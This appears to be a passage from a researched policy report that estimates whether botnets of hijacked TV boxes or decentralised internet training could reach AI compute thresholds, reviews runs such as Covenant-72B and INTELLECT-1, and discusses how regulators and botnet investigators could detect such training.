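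A batch of 63 million tokens is enough to give about 35,000 boxes 1,800 tokens each. Together, those boxes perform 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, slightly less than one H100 in normal use. XCPE's other 1.26 million boxes would shorten the computing time but not the sending time, so they would not raise the pool's top speed. The earlier estimate of 33 H100s for the whole botnet assumed no communication.

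Dividing the model within its layers can avoid this limit. Xue and colleagues propose a system in which a central server distributes small pieces of each multiplication and collects the results, so each device has less to send as the pool grows. In their simulations, doubling the number of devices made this system 1.8 times as fast. A method designed for data centres became only 1.3 times as fast, and one designed for home devices slowed down when the pool grew from 32 devices to 64.

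This is the best published argument that a large pool of weak devices could train a large model, but it is weak evidence that a botnet could. Xue and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, and they assumed phones and laptops that were charging and a server on a 200 Gbit/s connection. Their timings are also hard to reconcile. One table gives 16.6 seconds per batch for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 devices, while another gives 1,037 seconds for the same model and batch size on 1,024 devices. Their fastest figure for a 70-billion-parameter model is 30.4 seconds per batch on 1,024 devices. At that rate, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 175 years.

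### Slow and missing devices

A synchronised step finishes only when its slowest participant does. Xue and colleagues simulated a pool of 32 devices in which a fifth were ten times slower than the rest, and existing methods slowed down tenfold. Data centres have the same problem even though their machines are nearly identical. Meta found that a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others. A slow machine in a key search doesn't hold up the others.

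Devices that disappear cause more trouble than slow ones. If each device has a probability *p* of dropping out in any hour, a pool of *N* devices loses one every 1/(*N* × *p*) hours on average. Xue and colleagues assume a rate of 1% per hour, which they consider conservative:

| Devices in the pool | Average time between losses |
|---|---|
| 128 | 47 minutes |
| 512 | 12 minutes |
| 1,024 | just under 6 minutes |
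| 9,000 (one copy of a 290-billion-parameter model) | 40 seconds |
| 1.3 million | 0.3 seconds |

The last two rows extend the calculation to larger pools. Data-centre chips are much more reliable than home devices. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that jobs on 1,024 chips failed about every 7.9 hours, based on 11 months of records from two of Meta's clusters. A pool of 1,024 home devices would therefore lose a member about 80 times as often as one of those jobs failed.

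Losing a device stops synchronised work because the standard programs for averaging gradients can't finish without every machine's contribution. If the model is divided among the machines, the others also need the part that the missing device held. The pool then has to load that part onto another device and may have to repeat work done since the last saved copy.

Professional teams plan their operations around failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 chips in which any chip failure meant restarting the job, so the team kept four spare servers ready. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta had 466 interruptions, about one every three hours. It still spent over 90% of the time on useful training because automated tools handled nearly all the interruptions.

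Restarting from the last save after every failure would not work on home devices. Kokolis and colleagues say that large jobs typically save their progress once an hour, so each failure loses about half an hour of work. A pool of 1,024 home devices would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of getting through an hour without losing a device, so it would almost never reach the next save.

When a machine fails during data-parallel training, the remaining machines can average the gradients they have and continue. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), from Meta and other institutions, describes a method that takes only the affected copy of the model offline while the other copies keep training. At around 100,000 chips, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred volunteers, at least one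 participant had network problems in most training steps. They therefore averaged gradients in small groups, so that one failure affects only a few other participants.

Epoch AI considers unreliable devices an engineering problem that developers can solve. That seems right for modest pools of capable machines, but more doubtful when thousands of devices share one copy of a model. Xue and colleagues estimate that existing methods take around 50 seconds to replace a lost device. If the whole pool waits each time, a group of 9,000 devices that loses one every 40 seconds would lose devices faster than it could replace them. Their own system recovers at least 100 times as fast in simulation. But they assume that devices fail independently, and many owners in one time zone may switch off their TV boxes at about the same time each night.

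In a key search, losing a device at any of these rates only means that the coordinator has to hand out its range again.

### Key search and training compared

| | Key search | Training one large model |
|---|---|---|
| Message size | About 650 bytes per machine every half hour in DESCHALL, at most | A full gradient each way at every step in data parallelism: 128 MB for 32 million parameters, 2.7 TB for 671 billion |
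| Waiting | None, since each machine works at its own pace | All machines wait for the slowest at every synchronisation |
| Memory | A small program and a range of keys | 16 bytes per parameter, plus intermediate results: at least 4.6 TB for 290 billion parameters |
| Loss of a device | Someone else searches its range | The step stalls, or the pool loses a gradient or part of the model |
| Doubling the pool | Twice as fast | 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast for two methods in Xue and colleagues' simulations, and no faster once sending takes up all the time |

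One kind of training belongs in the middle column. Diskin and colleagues mention MLC@Home, a project whose volunteers trained many small, independent models without needing to communicate with each other. A botnet could divide that work as easily as a key search. But operation thresholds apply to each model separately, so a million tiny models do not count as one frontier model, however many operations they take in total.

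### Dividing FLOP by FLOP/s

The most likely mistake at this step is to divide a run's total FLOP by the pool's total speed and treat the result as the training time. For XCPE's 1.3 million boxes, the division gives 89 days for a run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would train a model with about 29 billion parameters on 580 billion tokens. With batches of 16 million tokens, the size Meta used for most of Llama 3's training, the run would need about 36,000 steps. In plain data parallelism, sending and receiving the gradient over a 60 Mbit/s connection would take 8.5 hours per step, so communication alone would take about 35 years. Each box would also need 460 GB of memory.

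Methods that cut traffic could bring the training time far below 35 years, but no method can finish the same arithmetic on the same pool in less than 89 days. The 89 days is a minimum, so an assessor can use it to rule out a claimed training time but not to confirm one.

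## How far training over ordinary internet connections has got

In March 2026 a group called Covenant AI published Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that at least 70 participants had trained together over the internet. The run took about six months and more than 110,000 steps. Plain data parallelism could not have produced the model in that time, because uploading one full gradient for a model of that size takes almost six hours at 110 Mbit/s, and the uploads alone would have lasted over 70 years.

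The difference comes from low-communication training, methods in which machines synchronise less often or send less data each time. These methods are the best evidence against the claim that nobody can train a large model outside a data centre.

### Synchronising less often

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The participants then average their changes, update their copies to match, and start again. Epoch AI reports that participants could train for up to 500 steps between synchronisations with only a small loss of quality, cutting traffic 500-fold.

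The earlier example with one number, *w*, shows where the loss comes from. The best value of *w* is 4 for machine A's data and 1 for machine B's, and the best compromise is 3.7.

| Steps between synchronisations | Value they settle on | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 2.61 | 20 |

When the machines average after every 10 steps, they lose very little. After 100, each one has moved most of the way to its own answer, and the averaged result is poor. Real training can go longer between averages because every participant gets a similar mix of text, so their copies diverge less.

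The loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI reads later DiLoCo experiments as showing that going from one to eight costs as much quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Eight is three doublings and 10,000 is about 13.3, so if the pattern held, 10,000 participants would need

1.5<sup>13.3/3</sup> ≈ 6 times

as many FLOP for the same result. This is a long extrapolation, and none of the large runs comes near it. Covenant-72B used at most 20 participants' contributions at a time.

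Compute thresholds count all operations equally, even when training is inefficient. If training over the internet took six times as much compute as training in a data centre, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the model would only be about as good as one trained in a data centre with 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

### Sending less each time

Participants can also shrink their messages by rounding each number, for example from 32 bits to 8, or by sending only the largest changes. Covenant-72B's method, SparseLoCo, does both. It divides most of the model's changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only 64 from each (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block.

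- Full block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Compression makes each block 146 times smaller. Each participant stores the changes it left out and adds them to the next round's, so small corrections tend to arrive late instead of getting lost. Because participants also synchronised only every 30 steps, each one uploaded about 4,400 times less than in plain data parallelism.

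Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, which would mean the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run paused for 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of computing, even though its model was a seventh of the size.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection limits in the same paper, 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. A compressed message for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the messages of 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip and not to each eight-chip server. If they applied to the whole server, the chips were computing only about 60% of the time, and the run would still have worked, but more slowly.

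### Splitting a model by layers

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo don't reduce the memory each participant needs. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy of a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.15 TB during training, so Covenant AI expected every participant to bring a server with at least eight Nvidia B200s, the generation of data-centre chips after the H100. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz says that renting such a server costs about $50 an hour and that almost nobody can join on those terms. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which develops a competing method, but the price supports his point.

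The competing approach, model parallelism by layer, divides the model's layers among machines, which send each other intermediate results. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) estimate that these messages must shrink by a factor of 100 to 300 before transfer times over the internet resemble those in a data centre.

The start-up Pluralis cut the time needed to send a layer's results by a factor of about 100. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters in 32 layers. For a text of about 4,000 tokens, each layer's results come to 67 MB, which takes 5 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s, or about three minutes for all 32 layers. Pluralis changed the model's design so that these results can be rebuilt from a much shorter list of numbers, which takes only 0.05 seconds to send.

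Communication takes up a smaller share of training time for larger models. Epoch AI notes that as a model's layers get wider, the messages between them grow in proportion to the width, while the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. However, each participant has to store and compute a larger layer, so the advantage goes to people with powerful machines.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, go further and train each block of layers separately, with its own training objective, so that no participant has to wait for results from another block. On a small text model, this came close to ordinary training. They then simulated unreliable connections on a single graphics chip. When 86% of the updates arrived in time, the model was as good as when all of them did, but quality fell sharply when fewer than roughly 60% did. In the worst setting,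 no updates arrived in time and the model learned nothing.

### The largest runs

Several projects have used these methods for real training runs. The FLOP figure for INTELLECT-1 comes from Epoch AI, and the others are calculated with the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 servers | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
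| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants' machines | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | Over 1,700 consumer graphics cards | 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 20 servers with 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B, May 2026 | 8 billion | 532 billion | Home graphics cards and rented machines | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
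| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centres | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | Home graphics cards and rented machines | 4.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

All of them fall far short of the frontier thresholds.

| Run | Compared with 10<sup>23</sup> | Compared with 10<sup>25</sup> | Compared with 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
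| Covenant-72B | 4.8 times | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 times | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Pluralis-8B | 26% | 0.26% | 0.026% |
| Pluralis-13B | 4.9% | 0.049% | 0.0049% |
| Node0-7.5B | 1.6% | 0.016% | 0.0016% |
| Orion-100B | 0.66% | 0.0066% | 0.00066% |

Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B both exceed 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations of training compute, so the European Commission would probably treat them as general-purpose models. Covenant AI would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 210 times as much to reach California's.

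**Covenant-72B** is the largest completed training run over the internet with public figures. Templar's *checkpoint one*, an early announcement from the project, says the run began on 12 September and aimed for at least 1.2 trillion tokens. It ended slightly short of that, and Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the schedule because fewer participants joined than planned. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part and earn rewards through a blockchain.

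Its speed follows from the published settings:

1. In each round, one participant trains on 30 batches of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long. That is 11.8 million tokens.
2. The arithmetic is 6 × 72 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 11.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 5.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in 20 minutes, or 4.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.
3. On average the run used the work of 16.9 participants, which makes about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

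So some 135 chips supplied more than five times the estimated computing power of XCPE's 1.3 million TV boxes.

On average, 24.4 participants sent in work each round, but the project used only 16.9 contributions and discarded the rest. The EU's hardware-based method would also count the discarded work, which may bring the total to nearly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports a score of 61.1% for an earlier version of Covenant-72B. The final stage of training used selected, higher-quality text, which may account for part of the improvement. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have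 enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but that looks a little old-fashioned now.

Training with a lot of computing doesn't guarantee a good model. A version of Consilience 40B that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score about 25%. Its developer, Nous Research, later described the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as a milestone that proved training over the internet could work at this size. Nous then moved on to smaller experiments aimed at quality.

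**Node0-7.5B.** Pluralis's first public run is the closest of these to a pool of household machines. Snewin reports that 303 participants contributed over 1,700 consumer graphics cards, many on connections slower than 100 Mbit/s, and that the model improved about as fast as a comparison model trained in one place. The run lasted just over three weeks and used 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, so the entire pool averaged less than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, roughly what two H100s deliver in normal use. Many of the cards probably took part for only some of the time.

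Dropouts were so common that Pluralis treated them as normal. In some rounds, a machine averaged its gradient with only a tenth of the others holding the same layers. Repeating every failed exchange would have taken too long, so Pluralis let training continue with slightly mismatched copies of the layers and synchronized them later.

Pluralis' more recent runs, listed in its *What is Agora?*, also accept machines from large cloud companies and rental marketplaces. The 8-billion-parameter run used about 15 times as much computing as Node0. The 13-billion-parameter run used less than the 8-billion-parameter one because Pluralis meant it as a test of new software.

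### Claims of larger models

Some projects have trained models with more than 72 billion parameters, but none of them used more total compute than Covenant-72B. Cruz calls Orion-100B the largest training run over the open internet to his knowledge, but it is the largest only by parameter count. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money, when the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed 2 trillion.

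Orion-100B shows that splitting a model by layers can be efficient. While training, its 48 chips ran about 65% as fast as they would have in one data centre. But they were data-centre chips, with a typical upload speed of 856 Mbit/s. The company's first attempt, in June 2025, let anyone help train a 15-billion-parameter model, and the attempt collapsed almost immediately from overload and sabotage.

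The company 0G, which promotes its own training software, DiLoCoX, gives the software's scale as 107 billion parameters. 0G compares DiLoCoX with Covenant-72B, describing the first as a general framework and the second as a working model that people can download.

In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported plans for a far larger run on the network that produced Covenant-72B. As of early December, there is no known public report of a result.

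Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a conventional academic project to train an open research model that uses 23 billion parameters per token. Training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total. The run started around the beginning of September on donated computing, and Open Athena expected the main training to end on 1 December, which would be half the time Covenant-72B took.

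### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to split among distant machines than the training described so far. The model produces many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Machines can generate answers without contacting each other and can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the computing in very large future projects to go into this kind of work.

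The biggest example of training over the internet is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes generated answers to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. A separate group of training nodes used the answers to update the model. Epoch AI reports that generating the answers took four times as much computing as the updates, so four fifths of the computing needed very little coordination.

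Generating answers is the part of AI training that most resembles a key search, but it is much harder than testing a key because each machine has to hold the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, QwQ-32B takes up 64 GB, and each new version takes 85 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. Storing the parameters at lower precision would reduce both figures, but the model still wouldn't fit in a TV box's memory.

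Machines can also split a model between them to generate text, as Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project did. But a language model generates one token at a time, and each token must pass through every machine in turn. With 512 MB of usable memory per device, a copy of QwQ-32B would need 125 devices. At 50 milliseconds per message, a token would take about 6 seconds and a 10,000-token answer about 17 hours.

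INTELLECT-2 also started from a model that someone else had already trained. For its successor, the larger INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used a centralised setup.

### Phones and laptops

Research on everyday devices has produced one modest measurement and several calculations. In *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge*, Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a phone, a laptop and a graphics card. A hundred steps took 3,510 seconds on the phone, 480 on the laptop and 250 on the card.

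The phone's actual speed follows from the size of the job:

1. 100 steps × 16 texts × 512 tokens = 819,200 tokens.
2. 6 × 125 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 819,200 ≈ 6.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP.
3. 6.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> / 3,510 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s.

The measured speed is about 3% of the 5 to 7 trillion FLOP/s that the same group gives for phones elsewhere. The phone had an older chip, so a new one would do better, and small models use any hardware inefficiently. But at the measured speed, the 1.3 million phones that could in theory reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in six months would need about 14 years.

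The experiment suggests, however, that the 512 MB the group gives as the memory limit for one phone app is not absolute. A model with 125 million parameters normally needs 2 GB for training, four times that limit.

The results for larger models are based on assumed conditions rather than measurements of real pools. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the group assumed 15 identical phones with identical connections. For models larger than that, it assumed an idealised training method without the inefficiencies of real methods.

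The group's main result, from a simulation, is that thousands of phones and laptops can match cloud training, but for the largest models the comparison is with a single A100 that has to keep part of its data in slower memory. In the simulation, 1,024 devices train a 70-billion-parameter model six times as fast as that one chip. This requires each device to deliver about 1.8 trillion FLOP/s, ten times what the real phone reached.

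The system also cannot train anything without its central server, which keeps the model and makes every update. Xue and colleagues price the server at $4.46 an hour, excluding charges for network traffic, and describe the phones and laptops as spare machines whose owners have opted in. The design uses these volunteers' devices to get more out of a data-centre server.

### Epoch AI's forecast after a year

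In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had grown 5-fold a year. The largest runs overall were still about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubted that it would catch up this decade, because the projects would struggle to find enough hardware.

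Growth in 2026 was much slower than the trend. At 20-fold a year, the record should have risen 400-fold in the two years after INTELLECT-1, to about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used only 8 times as much compute, a rate of roughly 5-fold a year. No known run has passed it in the nine months since. On this evidence, internet training has not been closing the gap. But the record moves in jumps, so a single trillion-parameter run could put it back on trend.

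The methods did about as well as Epoch AI expected. It had calculated that smaller messages would allow a model 8 times the size of INTELLECT-1, and Covenant-72B is 7 times the size. But a model 8 times larger should also train on about 8 times as much text, which takes 64 times the computing. Covenant AI had only enough computing to train on a tenth more text than INTELLECT-1 did. This supports Epoch AI's view that the main limit is the supply of machines, not the connections between them.

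Epoch AI may have overestimated that supply. It put the effective speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, more than ten times the 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s that the published settings imply. The network would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about four months at Epoch AI's figure, but would need four and a half years at the lower one.

Training over the internet could cross a legal compute threshold without catching up with the frontier, because the thresholds stay fixed until someone changes them. If the record for training compute over the internet grows 5-fold a year from Covenant-72B, a run will pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in early 2028 and 10<sup>26</sup> in mid-2029. At 20-fold a year, both would happen by the beginning of 2028. The project most likely to do this would have willing participants and a great deal of expensive hardware. Epoch AI's most optimistic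 scenario, in which today's networks grow 3,000-fold, is modelled on Bitcoin, which runs on about $30 billion worth of equipment that people bought to earn money.

### Graphics cards and cameras

Even the weakest machines in these runs were in a different class from a hijacked household device.

| | Covenant-72B server | Node0 graphics card | XCPE TV box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in use | About 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s at peak, for two typical cards | About 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s in use |
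| Memory | About 1.15 TB for one copy of the model | 2.4 GB for one layer, plus working space | Often 1 or 2 GB in total |
| Upload speed | 110 Mbit/s or more | Often under 100 Mbit/s | Perhaps 17 Mbit/s, judging by Kimwolf's attacks |
| Owner | Joins for a reward | Chooses to join | Doesn't know |

The memory row is the most informative. Node0 had the lowest requirements for participants of any run, yet each participant had to download 2.4 GB for a single layer. That is more than the memory of a typical TV box, and a camera or router has far less. A model with layers small enough to fit on these devices could hardly reach a frontier threshold.

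The owners' willingness to take part also mattered. Covenant AI always had a few more participants than it needed, so a replacement was ready when one left.

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained over the internet on rented or privately owned servers worth $50 an hour. The "consumer hardware" used for Node0 was gaming-class graphics cards volunteered by their owners. Neither result is evidence about what cameras and routers can do. Before applying any such result to a botnet, an assessor should check whether the hijacked devices have as much memory as the least powerful machine that took part.

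## What regulators could see and which rules would need changing

Regulators cannot measure training compute themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers supply. If a developer doesn't report a training run, the authorities have to learn of it from someone else. For a run in a data centre, that could be the cloud provider, the chip seller or the electricity supplier. None of them would know about a run on hijacked cameras and TV boxes, but many other people look for botnets.

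### What oversight relies on

**Reports by developers.** The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts when a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, but the law leaves open when that is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares six possible moments, from early planning to the end of training. It recommends the moment when the developer commits its computing resources, at most two weeks before training starts. By then the developer can reliably estimate the computing it will need, and it hasn't yet used most of it. A hijacker who planned to release a model in the EU would also have to notify the Commission, but would have to admit a crime to do so.

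Cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that these companies should keep records for regulators and act as intermediaries. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use, and has done so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though only in cooperative cloud environments. Know-your-customer rules, which banks already follow, would add a check on the customer's identity. But these records and checks would not cover hijacked TV boxes, because nobody rents those from a cloud company. They would cover a central server, like the one that Xue and colleagues' system needs, only if the operator rented it from a cloud company.

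**Chip sales.** A register of advanced AI chips is feasible because few factories make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide produced chips in the most advanced size classes. Household devices run on cheap, ordinary processors, which such a register is not meant to include.

**Electricity.** BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A botnet could use much more without anyone noticing. If each of XCPE's 1.3 million boxes drew an extra 3 watts when busy (an assumed figure), the total would be 3.9 megawatts, 26 times as much as BLOOM. Yet each household would use only about 2 extra kilowatt-hours a month. The botnet would also draw about 170 times as much power as the 33 H100s that could do the same arithmetic, which would need about 23 kilowatts.

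Even in a data centre, power use shows only that the machines are working hard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often monitoring power use would misclassify other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

### Checking declared and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish developers who report a run but understate its size from those who don't report it at all.

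A regulator can check a reported figure by comparing the hardware-based estimate with the architecture-based one. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat a factor of more than ten as evidence that something is wrong. The comparison also works for models trained over the internet, such as Covenant-72B, for which the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5. A regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity used. Comparing estimates can expose inconsistent figures but can't prove fraud, because all the numbers come from the developer.

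Cloud companies could provide independent data from their records showing the most compute a customer's training run could have used. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments to cooperate. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company for the data as proof of compliance.

To detect unreported training runs, the study proposes know-your-customer rules and a map of large computing clusters. Regulators could build the map from company announcements, compulsory reports and chip sales. In suspicious cases, they could also use satellite images and energy data. Such a map is realistic because few organisations own enough AI chips to cross the EU threshold. However, it would not reveal a botnet of TV boxes, which contains no AI chips and occupies no site of its own.

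Two of the study's other methods don't depend on where the machines are. The first is to test a finished model and estimate its training compute from its performance, since researchers know roughly how a language model's performance improves with compute. A regulator could do this with a botnet-trained model once somebody released it, but the estimate would probably be too low, because training over the internet takes more compute to reach the same quality. Even so, a capable model with no known developer would attract scrutiny.

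The second is whistleblowing. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues have employees of AI developers and cloud companies in mind, but some botnets are also run by companies, whose employees could report them. According to Google, an established manufacturer developed and operated XCPE.

The most reliable check would be a chip that keeps a tamper-proof log of its own work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such chips and another four years to deploy them widely enough. The chips would go into new data-centre hardware, so they would not cover the TV boxes already in people's homes.

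### Who looks for botnets

The NetNut takedown in July 2026 brought together most of the people who could notice AI training on hijacked devices, though none of them were looking for it. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, reports that the FBI and Google worked with Lumen, which operates a large part of the internet's backbone, with criminal investigators from the US tax authority, and with the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines. Independent researchers had already studied the software and linked the network to a listed company, Alarum Technologies, which said it would cooperate with the authorities. The FBI seized hundreds of domains, while Google disabled the accounts used to control the devices and used Android to warn their owners.

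**Device makers and platforms.** A manufacturer knows its own devices best, but the XCPE botnet shows that it may not report on them reliably. Google, the company behind the operating system, turned out to be a better source of information. *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has since banned the botnet's maker from producing devices with preloaded Google apps.

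**Internet providers.** In plain data parallelism, a TV box training the largest model it could hold would upload 128 MB every 37 seconds, the time each step takes. That is about 300 GB a day, far more than most homes upload in a month. Low-communication training would upload much less, so a provider might not notice it. Providers can also look for the infection. After the Sality takedown, Shadowserver worked with them to find infected machines (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*).

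In March 2026, US authorities disrupted the control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, about three months after XLab had logged Kimwolf's devices. The US Justice Department says Canada and Germany acted at the same time against the people who ran the botnets. SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* adds that several major security and technology companies took part.

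Other botnets have lasted much longer. According to Google, Videostrong sold devices with the XCPE backdoor for several years. Sality survived for 23 years, largely because it had no central server for the police to seize. Europol traces the work against it back to 2017, so for at least its last nine years the authorities knew about it but had not managed to shut it down. When they did, they still didn't name the person or group behind it.

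A training run on XCPE's boxes would need at least 89 days to reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so it might well finish before anyone took the botnet down. It would need at least 24 years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is slightly longer than the Sality botnet lasted. Investigators would therefore have the most time to catch the runs that frontier thresholds are meant to cover.

This record is limited evidence because it contains only botnets that somebody found. Most of them attacked or defrauded outsiders, who had reason to complain, and a botnet that only trained a model would produce fewer complaints. But researchers who find a botnet usually take its software apart to see what it does, and a program that fills hundreds of megabytes of a TV box's memory with model data would be hard to mistake for advertising fraud. It would probably also make the box play video badly.

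### The dispute over thresholds

Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that training across many sites will help make compute thresholds obsolete. He wrote it after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Part of his case rests on two real coverage problems that apply equally to models trained in a single building. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If legislators raise it, they miss smaller models that have become just as capable. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, some models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests.

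He makes a different argument about training across many sites, which he says could make the full scale of a run harder for governments to see. He says know-your-customer rules would be weakened most, because each data centre operator can see only what happens on its own machines. For an operation threshold, this is purely a problem of detection. He expects methods for training across sites to improve because nearly every AI developer would benefit from them. But he is mainly thinking of several data centres working together. He considers a version like Folding@home unlikely, and a botnet of cameras is a more extreme case than that.

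Kryś and colleagues share the worry about detection and are also concerned that nobody could shut down a fully decentralised run. They think work on identifying cloud customers and monitoring workloads is progressing too slowly. However, they expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training changes how developers can connect their chips but still requires a great many. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement that smaller projects invent. Advanced chips need very fast memory too, which often accounts for nearly half their cost.

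Household devices support Kryś and colleagues' point, because TV boxes and cameras fall short on memory more than on anything else. Kryś and colleagues accept that governments may not need to intervene at all, as long as decentralised projects stay well behind the frontier and society has time to build defences.

Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres, the rules can't reach models small enough to be trained over the internet. No known run over the internet has reached a frontier threshold, though this could change around 2028. Hijacked household devices could train only much smaller models. Some enforcement, such as testing released models and prosecuting botnet operators, doesn't depend on data centres.

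Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of governing AI by controlling computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls his the strongest sceptical position in the literature and reports that he considers control over computing in general unrealistic at best. In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller argues that what people call AI is simply what data, computing power, networks and software do together, so a state would need "total control of distributed computing" to govern it. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) adds that such proposals are often either unworkable or would concentrate power dangerously. He would rather regulate particular uses of machine learning.

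The laws in force are much more modest than what Mueller describes, since they place duties on a small number of developers and don't try to supervise every computer. His objection is much stronger against a plan to find every training run, including any on household devices. The state would have to know what millions of televisions are computing to catch runs that would almost certainly be too small to reach the thresholds. Rules on particular uses of a model would apply however it was trained, but they wouldn't help before anyone used it, for instance if someone stole a dangerous model from its developer.

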